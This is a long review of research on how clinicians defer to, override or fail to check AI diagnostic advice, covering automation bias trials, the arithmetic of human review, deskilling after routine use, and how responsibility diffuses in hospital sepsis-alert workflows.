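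*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. The review reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

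### Trials with deliberately wrong language-model advice

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for the first of two closely related trials. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

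*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians' reasoning scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Three reviewers scored the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The physicians' top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

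The average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who read it. The flawed group also received sound advice on three cases. If it scored as well on those as the other group did, its average on the three flawed cases was about 62%. The average also includes participants who didn't look at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the trial had no group without AI, so, like the mammography study, it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. It does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice.

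A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design in 2026 with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians saw ChatGPT recommendations that contained clinically significant errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numeric rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

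Physicians can use a case-specific warning, at least when it is a good one. Other models may be fairly good at spotting an error that a researcher has inserted, but worse at spotting errors they would have made themselves. If they miss one, the traffic light would give a wrong recommendation a reassuring colour.

### Physicians who first answered alone

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that the software made by itself. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from a system called CORA, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

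The physicians first answered alone, so the reported counts show the effects of good and bad advice separately. After seeing CORA's advice, physicians' accuracy rose from about 73% to 90% on the questions it got right and fell from 52% to 34% on those it got wrong. The questions CORA got wrong were evidently harder for the physicians too, so wrong advice tends to come when a doctor is least able to recognise it.

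The main experiments differ a lot in what they compare:

| Experiment | Without AI | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 27 radiologists | No unaided readings | 79.7% to 82.3%, depending on experience | 19.8% to 45.5%, depending on experience |
| Vignettes with ChatGPT-4o, 44 physicians | No unaided group | 84.9% | 73.3%, with errors in half of the cases |
| Skin questions with CORA, 46 physicians | 70.8% | About 90% | About 34% |
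| Skin photographs, 153 primary care doctors | 11.5% | About 33%, for correct and wrong advice together | No significant change |

The last row comes from Xu and colleagues, whose doctors seem to have resisted wrong advice almost completely.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake independently rather than deferred to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors and an AI assistant make the same mistake. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with the assistant's suggestions on screen and some with them hidden. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in about 56% of consultations with the suggestions visible and about 39% with them hidden. The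 17-point difference is a better estimate of deference than the 56%, but it was not statistically significant in a study this small.

Overall, the assistant helped physicians include the correct diagnosis among their top three more often, in 74.6% of assisted consultations compared with 62.3% of unassisted ones. The comparison favors the assistant, however, because the unassisted physicians had no reference materials. The paper also lists the assistant's maker among its authors' affiliations.

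### What makes deference stronger or weaker

More experienced clinicians are usually less likely to defer to AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw an AI recommendation. When it contradicted their first answer, professors accepted it 65.8% of the time and senior residents 84.0%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

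Xu and colleagues report the most optimistic result about experience. They showed 153 primary care doctors photographs of skin conditions, and wrong AI predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Medical students deferred more on the same task. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's university department, Columbia DBMI, the lead author suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence.

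That may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI was wrong in about 2.5 of the 12 cases each doctor saw, or roughly 380 cases across all the doctors. If the doctors were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, the AI's errors could have changed only about 44 correct diagnoses. The study also found that the doctors who performed worst alone deferred most, so the people with the most to gain from the tool may also be the easiest to mislead.

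The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the researchers checked whether AI advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in only 29, so on this measure the advice did more harm than good. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. The researchers had too little usable data for a formal statistical test. The result offers some support for the FDA's concern about urgent decisions, though it suggests that time pressure makes doctors' mistakes larger rather than more frequent.

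Clinicians defer more on difficult tasks partly because the advice is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to corroborate. For example, a clinician can check a cell count by tediously recounting the cells, but has no similar way to check a prediction that a patient will deteriorate within a day.

### Explanations and citations

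Adding explanations to AI advice, an obvious remedy for blind deference, has had disappointing results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a study of 76 dermatologists, did find that accuracy rose, from 79.9% with plain AI predictions to 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations.

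Xu and colleagues compared four versions of their tool: a prediction with only a confidence level, a heat map over the photograph, a set of similar images, and a written explanation from a language model. They also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. In this group, written explanations produced both the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right (13.4 percentage points) and the largest drop when it was wrong (21.1 points).

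Written explanations helped the doctors least and predictions without explanations helped them most, but the difference was about 8 points and not statistically significant. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, presents this as a finding that clinicians do best with no explanation. It is too early to tell hospitals to turn explanations off, and the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had written explanations.

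Doctors may defer to wrong AI advice when a citation appears to support it, although citations seem as if they should be safer than explanations because a doctor can read the source. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34.0% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

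The physicians read and used the sources, but they did not reliably notice when a passage about the right disease, or even the right drug, failed to establish the answer. The numbers are small, however, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A tempting wrong answer might therefore have made its citations look better, rather than the citations making the answer look better.

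*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may reconcile these findings. According to that research, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it in other cases. For example, a box around a suspected fracture shows a doctor where to check, while a fluent paragraph about why a rash is probably eczema mostly gives her more reasons to agree without helping her check the diagnosis.

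### Correct advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians also reject advice they should take. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one when the AI's suggestion was correct in only about 8%. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct initial decision even though the AI's suggestion was correct.

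Similarly, in the ear study, clinicians rejected about a fifth of the AI recommendations that contradicted them. Their final diagnosis was correct only 31.7% of the time when they rejected the recommendation, compared with 95.9% when they accepted it. After seeing the AI's output, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct answer and the clinician changed it anyway, so automation bias does not explain most of them.

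The physicians who used CORA failed to adopt its correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they needed it, and they gave up a correct answer after wrong advice in 17 cases. The primary care doctors who resisted wrong predictions about skin photographs also underused correct ones. The AI was correct in about 79% of cases, but the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in about 33%. Some of their resistance to wrong predictions may have come from a habit of disregarding the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

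This probably helps to explain why doctors with AI often do worse than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial of 50 physicians, found no significant benefit from giving them a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians in the trial had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), trials in 2025 and 2026 found that AI help improved physicians' performance, but the assisted physicians still did not reliably beat the AI.

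The gap was also large in a study of complex lung cancer by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. They asked 250 physicians to write treatment strategies and scored how fully each one met requirements that an expert panel had set for the case. Physicians averaged about 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with a reference search and 66 with the AI. The AI alone scored 19 points higher than the physicians who used it.

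That score rewards listing every relevant option and condition, which a busy surgeon may not bother to do for a case on paper. Some of the authors also work for the software's developer. The study fits the pattern of physicians not using useful advice, but it doesn't show that patients would do better if the physician simply copied the AI.

### When deferring is rational

If a tool is right more often than the doctor, deferring to it is usually the better bet and not necessarily a sign of laziness. The case for deferring was strong in the CORA experiment. CORA was right and the physician's first answer was wrong in 171 decisions, while the reverse was true in 48. If every physician had copied CORA every time, they would have been correct in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. They reached 82.6% using their own judgement about when to follow it.

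A physician who always knew whether CORA's answer or their own was right would have reached 94% accuracy. A doctor's judgement therefore has value, but only if the doctor can tell the tool's errors from its correct answers. Only CORA was right in 171 cases and only the physician in 48, so someone who overrides CORA on a vague feeling will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. To do better than copying CORA, physicians would have to be more than three and a half times as likely to keep their own answer when it was right as when it was wrong, but these physicians were less than twice as likely.

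CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. In 48 of those, the physician had started with the correct answer and would have lost it by copying CORA. Exam questions all count the same, but missing a melanoma is much worse than confusing two kinds of rosacea, so the policy with the best average accuracy may not be the safest.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used two experiments to test whether doctors learn from experience where a tool goes wrong. An AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Physicians then treated a series of these patients and saw results showing that all of them were equally sensitive, but struggled to learn this. Doctors in a hospital usually get less feedback than that. If the night doctor sends a patient home and the patient goes to another hospital, the doctor may never hear about it.

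### From vignettes to wards

These percentages can't predict how often AI advice will mislead doctors on a ward. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later readings, and the ChatGPT recommendations were wrong in half of the cases. A hospital would probably stop using a tool that was wrong this often. A better tool would give doctors fewer wrong answers to follow, but its record of being right might also make them less likely to question its advice. The experiments last about an hour, which is too short for doctors to build up that trust.

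Vignettes also leave out many of the chances to catch an error. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for a blood test. The woman treated for pneumonia may fail to improve, and someone may think of a clot the next day. In the CORA study, the researchers told participants not to consult colleagues or textbooks. But doctors answering a vignette also don't face the interruptions of a night shift, and a wrong answer harms nobody, so they may be more or less careful than usual.

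There is some evidence from practice, though from much older technology. Machines that record heart tracings have long printed an automatic interpretation at the top of the page. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of tracings that the software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians caught the error in the other three quarters, but many doctors can read a heart tracing themselves.

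## Whether clinicians can check what they sign

A hospital relies on the clinician who signs off an AI output to catch any mistakes in it, as most clinicians did with the mislabelled heart tracings. But a signature only shows that the clinician approved the output, and the clinician may have had no way of finding a mistake in it.

### What a meaningful review needs

To catch an AI error before it reaches the patient, a clinician needs information that doesn't come from the tool, time to use it, the skill to recognise the error, and the power to change what happens next. If any of these is missing, the review will probably fail, but the patient's record will look the same as it would after a successful review.

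In the chest X-ray case, the night doctor has independent information because he can open the image, but he may not have the skill to see a faint pneumothorax. The radiologist who reads the film in the morning has the image, the skill and the time, but the patient has already gone home, so the radiologist can no longer change the discharge. The doctor has signed the discharge and the radiologist signs the report, but neither was in a position to prevent the error.

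Clinicians may also lack the information or time to check what they sign. Suppose the hospital's clinic uses software that drafts replies to patients' messages. A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The draft says it's fine with food, but ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. Her message doesn't mention warfarin, so the doctor can catch the error only by opening her medication list, and he has thirty more messages to answer before his next patient.

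A clinician can also have the formal authority to change an outcome but rarely use it. If a hospital requires a written justification each time someone overrides the software but not when they agree with it, a tired doctor with a mild doubt will probably agree.

### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers prevent some errors and cause others, so adding one doesn't automatically make a tool safer. Suppose the tool is wrong in a share *p* of cases. The clinician catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, which leaves *p*(1 − *c*). The tool is right in the remaining 1 − *p* of cases, but the clinician wrongly overrides a share *o* of these and so adds (1 − *p*)*o* new errors. The error rate of the tool and reviewer together is:

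*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*o*

For example, in 1,000 cases with *p* = 5%, *c* = 40% and *o* = 2%, the tool makes 50 errors and the clinician catches 20, so 30 get through. The clinician also overrides 19 of the 950 correct outputs, which brings the total to 49 errors, compared with 50 without review.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the clinician catches more than he or she adds:

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*o*

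When the tool is wrong 5% of the time, it produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. Review therefore helps only if the clinician is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. In the example, the clinician is 20 times as likely, so review barely helps.

A more accurate tool makes this harder. If the tool's error rate falls to 1% and the clinician behaves as before, the clinician catches 4 of the 10 errors and adds about 20, so review more than doubles the number of errors, to about 26. The clinician would have to override much less often as the tool improved, and would need some way of knowing that it had improved.

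In the CORA experiment, physicians caught about a third of CORA's errors but also rejected about a tenth of its correct answers. As a result, they ended up with more errors than if they had accepted all of its answers.

According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA makes the broader claim that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats humans and AI working together. Its authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the chief executive of Curai Health (Advisory Board, 2026), so some of them may have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The formula shows how the claim could be true, but it doesn't follow merely from the AI being better on average. Suppose a clinician would do worse than the 5% tool when working alone, but overrides it only when something is plainly wrong. That clinician might catch 20% of the tool's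 errors and override 0.5% of its correct outputs, which would remove 10 errors and add about 5.

The formula also counts every error equally. If the 20 errors the clinician caught were missed blood clots and the 19 new ones were unnecessary scans, the review was well worth doing.

### Cases that are hard for both

A good clinician can still be a poor reviewer if he or she tends to err on the same cases as the tool. Let *h* be the share of the tool's errors on which the clinician's own judgement would also be wrong, and let *k* be the chance that a clinician whose judgement is right sticks to it when the tool's output differs. The share of the tool's errors that the clinician catches is then *c* = (1 − *h*)*k*, assuming that a clinician whose own judgement is wrong doesn't catch the error some other way.

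In the CORA experiment, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it about 65% of the time when CORA was wrong. The table continues the illustration of 1,000 cases, with *k* set at two thirds:

| Share of the tool's errors the clinician would also get wrong (*h*) | Share of errors caught (*c*) | Tool's errors caught | Errors left after review, including 19 new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
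| 10% | 60% | 30 of 50 | 39 |
| 40% | 40% | 20 of 50 | 49 |
| 70% | 20% | 10 of 50 | 59 |

A clinician who is right in 90% of all cases could be in any of these rows. A hospital therefore can't use its doctors' unaided accuracy to predict how well they will check a tool.

Doctors and AI tools are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A blurred film or a faint pneumothorax is hard for either to read, and a gap in the patient's record can mislead both. Sokol and colleagues add that developers mostly train predictive models to mimic human decisions, so the models can learn and repeat doctors' mistakes. In the CORA experiment, the physicians' own first answers were worse on the questions that CORA got wrong.

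The automation bias trials show that seeing wrong advice can make a doctor abandon a correct judgement, which lowers *k*. Overlap would remain a problem even if doctors did not have that bias.

### Time to review

Doctors often have little time for each message. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, a paper on AI-drafted replies, reports that primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, an average of 36 seconds each. Many of those messages need only a glance, and the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spends checking an AI draft. But a doctor who needs a minute to look through a patient's medications and recent results can't do that for every message without working much longer.

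Careful checking also reduces the time the tool saves. If a doctor needs 90 seconds to write a reply and 80 to check a draft against the record, the software saves 10 seconds. A hospital that expected to save a minute per message has, in effect, allowed only 30 seconds for the check. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, so clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

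*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, with mixed results so far. In real clinics, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. The drafts were usually longer than the clinicians' own replies. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measurements of the time saved were inconsistent.

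All that editing is mildly reassuring, because clinicians who edit a draft have presumably read it. As drafts improve, clinicians will have less to correct and so less reason to read closely, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

Less human review doesn't always mean worse care. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with about 106,000 participants, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The trial tested a whole screening workflow and measured patients' later results. It doesn't show that a radiologist can safely read a particular scan faster, or that a clinic can add a tool and then cut the time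 for checking its output.

### What clinicians can see of a tool

Clinicians often see a tool's conclusion but little of what produced it. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), which is mainly about legal blame, gives the example of software that recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes. The software uses coded electronic data, while the doctor also examines and talks to the patient, and so can notice that the patient couldn't manage injections or doesn't want them.

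It's harder for the doctor to notice that the tool is unreliable for this kind of patient. Lawton and colleagues point out that the doctor may know nothing about the training data, and so not realise that the tool is less accurate for people from some ethnic backgrounds. The FDA recommends that makers of decision support disclose such gaps, but a disclosure in the documentation doesn't help a doctor who only sees "start insulin" on the screen.

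In this design, the doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it with their own decision. Lawton and colleagues say this reduces the doctor to a "sense-check" on the machine. They also consider a doctor who decides first and then looks at the recommendation. This poses no difficulty when the two agree, but when they disagree, the doctor is no further along, because the recommendation doesn't show which of them is wrong.

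Deciding first still has some value because it gives the doctor an opinion that the tool hasn't influenced. But when the two disagree, the doctor needs a reason specific to the case. For example, if the screen showed that the software had used a blood sugar result from before the patient began a new diet, the doctor could sensibly discount the advice.

### Loss of skill after routine use

A clinician with enough time and information still needs to be able to recognise an error, and that ability might fade if software does the work every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

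Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of a patient's colonoscopy determined whether the software was on or off. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

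The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them.

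The study has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers list. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Doctors may have worked faster in the second period, and the researchers had no record of how long each bowel inspection took. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to return to normal by chance.

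The results with AI also raise doubts. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but the rate should have risen if the software helps at all. The patients or the pace of work may have changed, or the doctors may have become less attentive in general and the software only partly made up for it.

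Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
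|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate at the start. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result for their group is imprecise.

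The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after the software had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A doctor who expects help on most days may pay less attention on the days without it, then recover once the help is permanently gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

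A Japanese study is closer to the Polish conditions because doctors used the software in half of the rooms during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and found no decline in detection without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the software among its authors. Ordinary improvement with practice over three years could also hide a modest loss of skill.

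*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. That would be a serious problem that the adenoma detection rate would not reveal. However, the researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random, and an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, so the group without AI may simply have included more patients with cancer.

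These studies provide little evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors. A temporary lapse on days without AI is plausible, but the main evidence for it is one study with a serious confounder. Less is known about people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

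Some loss of skill may not matter. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This becomes unsafe if doctors can no longer cope when the tool is absent or misleading.

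A doctor who is supposed to catch the tool's misses needs the skill that the tool has taken over. These studies counted what doctors found with or without AI, but none directly measured how many of the AI's misses the doctors caught.

### Knowing when to trust and when to override

In a 2025 JAMA Health Forum article, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors argue that this arrangement asks too much of physicians, who are expected to know when to trust AI and when to override it. They call the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). AI should reduce errors and fatigue, but in their view the way organisations introduce it risks increasing both.

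Part of the burden is that a physician can be faulted either for following bad advice or for overriding good advice. People judge her decision once they know which advice was good, but she had to make it without knowing. Calling this burden "superhuman" seems only a mild exaggeration when the tool is accurate. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, she would have to be at least 99 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one to avoid adding errors overall.

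The burden is much lighter when the tool's errors are easy to recognise. If software measures a tumour and draws its outline on the scan, a radiologist can see at once if the outline includes part of a rib. The argument that checking is a superhuman task is strongest for predictions and treatment recommendations, where the clinician has nothing comparable to look at.

### The comparison with laboratory tests and specialists

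Clinicians have long relied on work they can't fully check. A doctor who treats a patient for low potassium doesn't repeat the measurement, and most doctors couldn't explain how the analyser works. A family doctor who acts on a cardiologist's advice usually can't check all of the cardiologist's reasoning. If clinicians can responsibly sign decisions that depend on laboratories and specialists, perhaps they can do the same with AI.

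The reply does show that clinicians don't need to understand a tool's inner workings. Lawton and colleagues accept this when the tool only provides information for the doctor and patient to weigh, and they compare such tools to the automated analysis of heart tracings. Clinicians also don't need to check every output fully, because they couldn't finish a shift if they had to verify everything they relied on.

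But a laboratory result usually leaves more of the judgement to the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion* distinguishes laboratory analysers, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, from AI, which supplies interpretations and suggested diagnoses. A doctor who sees a potassium result of 2.9 still has to work out why it is low and what to do about it. If the result seems implausible for a patient who looks well, the doctor can send another sample. Running the same AI model again on the same data may produce the same mistake.

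This distinction doesn't rule out the comparison with specialists, since a radiologist's report is also an interpretation. The emergency doctor can reasonably rely on it because the radiologist has looked at the whole film, can answer questions about it, and has a professional duty to the patient. Similarly, laboratory staff regularly test samples with known values and are responsible for detecting when an analyser has drifted.

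When a clinician relies on a laboratory or a specialist, someone else has already checked the work and is responsible for it, while the clinician is responsible for using the result sensibly. With many AI tools, the clinician's review is supposed to be that check, so comparing these tools to a laboratory or a specialist assumes a safeguard that may not exist.

Some AI tools could meet the standard we apply to laboratories. Suppose a hospital regularly compared its chest X-ray software with radiologists' reports, published the miss rate for each group of patients, and put a named person in charge of withdrawing the software if its performance got worse. An emergency doctor could then rely on it for any use those checks covered, much as he relies on a potassium result. In the invented hospital, however, nobody has checked how safe it is to send a patient home because a scan has no flag, and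 the doctor who signs the discharge can't work that out from the worklist.

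## How responsibility gets lost between people and organisations

The night doctor is the last of several people who contributed to the discharge. A company built the chest X-ray software, a hospital committee bought it, and an IT team connected it to the worklist and left the flags visible to the emergency department. Each may have done their job well, but nobody took responsibility for deciding what a missing flag would mean to the doctor on duty at two in the morning.

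An AI output can lack an owner because the hospital never decided who should deal with it. It can also have several owners who each feel less bound to act because others share the task, an effect called *responsibility diffusion*. Anyone who checks the hospital's procedures can see that an owner is missing. Diffusion is harder to detect because from the outside it looks like ordinary carelessness or overwork.

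### A sepsis alert from vendor to bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment matters, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk and alerts the staff. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, introduced one such alert. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, developed the algorithm. Ochsner tested it for six months on its own patients outside critical care and found it performed no worse than in Epic's larger population. Ochsner then sorted patients into four risk categories and showed interruptive alerts only for the top two, to avoid tiring the staff with warnings. Its information services team worked with physicians, nurses and informaticians to build the alerts and a checklist with a timer.

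Hospitals vary, but the work usually divides roughly like this:

| Who | What they settle | What they may leave to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the software scores patients | Whether it works for this hospital's patients |
| Purchasing committee | Whether the hospital buys it, and for which departments | Whether those departments have enough staff to respond |
| IT team | When an alert appears and on whose screen | Whether that person can do anything about it |
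| Person who sees the alert | Whether to pass it on | Whether the patient needs treatment |
| Person who may act | Whether to treat | Whether the treatment reaches the patient in time |
| Person who follows up | Whether the patient is improving | Whether anyone finds out why an alert was wrong or missing |

Ochsner's process was careful, but it still leaves room for an error that no one is clearly responsible for. Suppose the software rates a patient as medium risk, no alert interrupts anyone, and the patient deteriorates. Epic supplied the score but did not choose the hospital's cut-off. The people who chose the cut-off accepted that staff would miss some patients so that they would pay attention to the rest. That may well be the right choice, but the bedside nurse didn't make it and may not know about it.

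### Alerts for people who cannot treat

At Duke University Hospital, the rapid response nurses who receive the sepsis alerts can't order treatment. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians about Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. The nurses monitor the results from elsewhere in the hospital. When the screen shows that a patient is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis, a nurse reads the patient's record and phones the senior emergency physician, who decides whether to treat. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse makes sure that the team orders and completes the standard treatments.

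The nurse has the risk score but hasn't seen the patient. Physicians sometimes asked why a patient was rated high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them because the score comes without reasons. Nurses often waited for more results to appear in the record before they felt confident calling, even though the model is meant to catch sepsis early. One nurse said that a physician busy with a resuscitation might be unavailable for an hour or two. Another didn't argue with physicians who weren't worried about sepsis, because the physicians knew the patient and the nurse was only looking at a screen. This deference makes sense, but it means that nobody challenges a physician who wrongly dismisses a correct warning.

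The physicians complained that the calls interrupted them and often contained nothing new. They also had to find the resident and the bedside nurse afterwards to pass the message on. One nurse said some physicians worried at first that they could be sued for malpractice if they decided not to treat a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

Duke had good reasons for having nurses phone physicians about Sepsis Watch alerts. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that experience with an earlier system suggested that frontline staff, already tired of alerts, might be the wrong people to receive more. The physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they were more likely to ignore an electronic alert than a phone call. But Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* describes how Sepsis Watch disrupted working relationships, which the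 nurses then had to repair. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the nurses kept track of the physicians' schedules and moods. A hospital that adopted the model without the nurses would be missing part of Duke's system.

These interviews show where an alert can stall, but Sandhu and colleagues did not measure whether any patient was treated late. Four of the 15 people they interviewed had helped to develop the programme. Duke used the findings to change the procedure so that nurses no longer had to call about a patient if the physician had already begun treatment or had clearly judged that the patient did not have sepsis.

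The separation between noticing a problem and treating it is older than AI. *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* describes a hospital where nurses complete a sepsis checklist at each shift change. If it is positive, they must notify the physician and draw blood, but they can't start antibiotics without an order.

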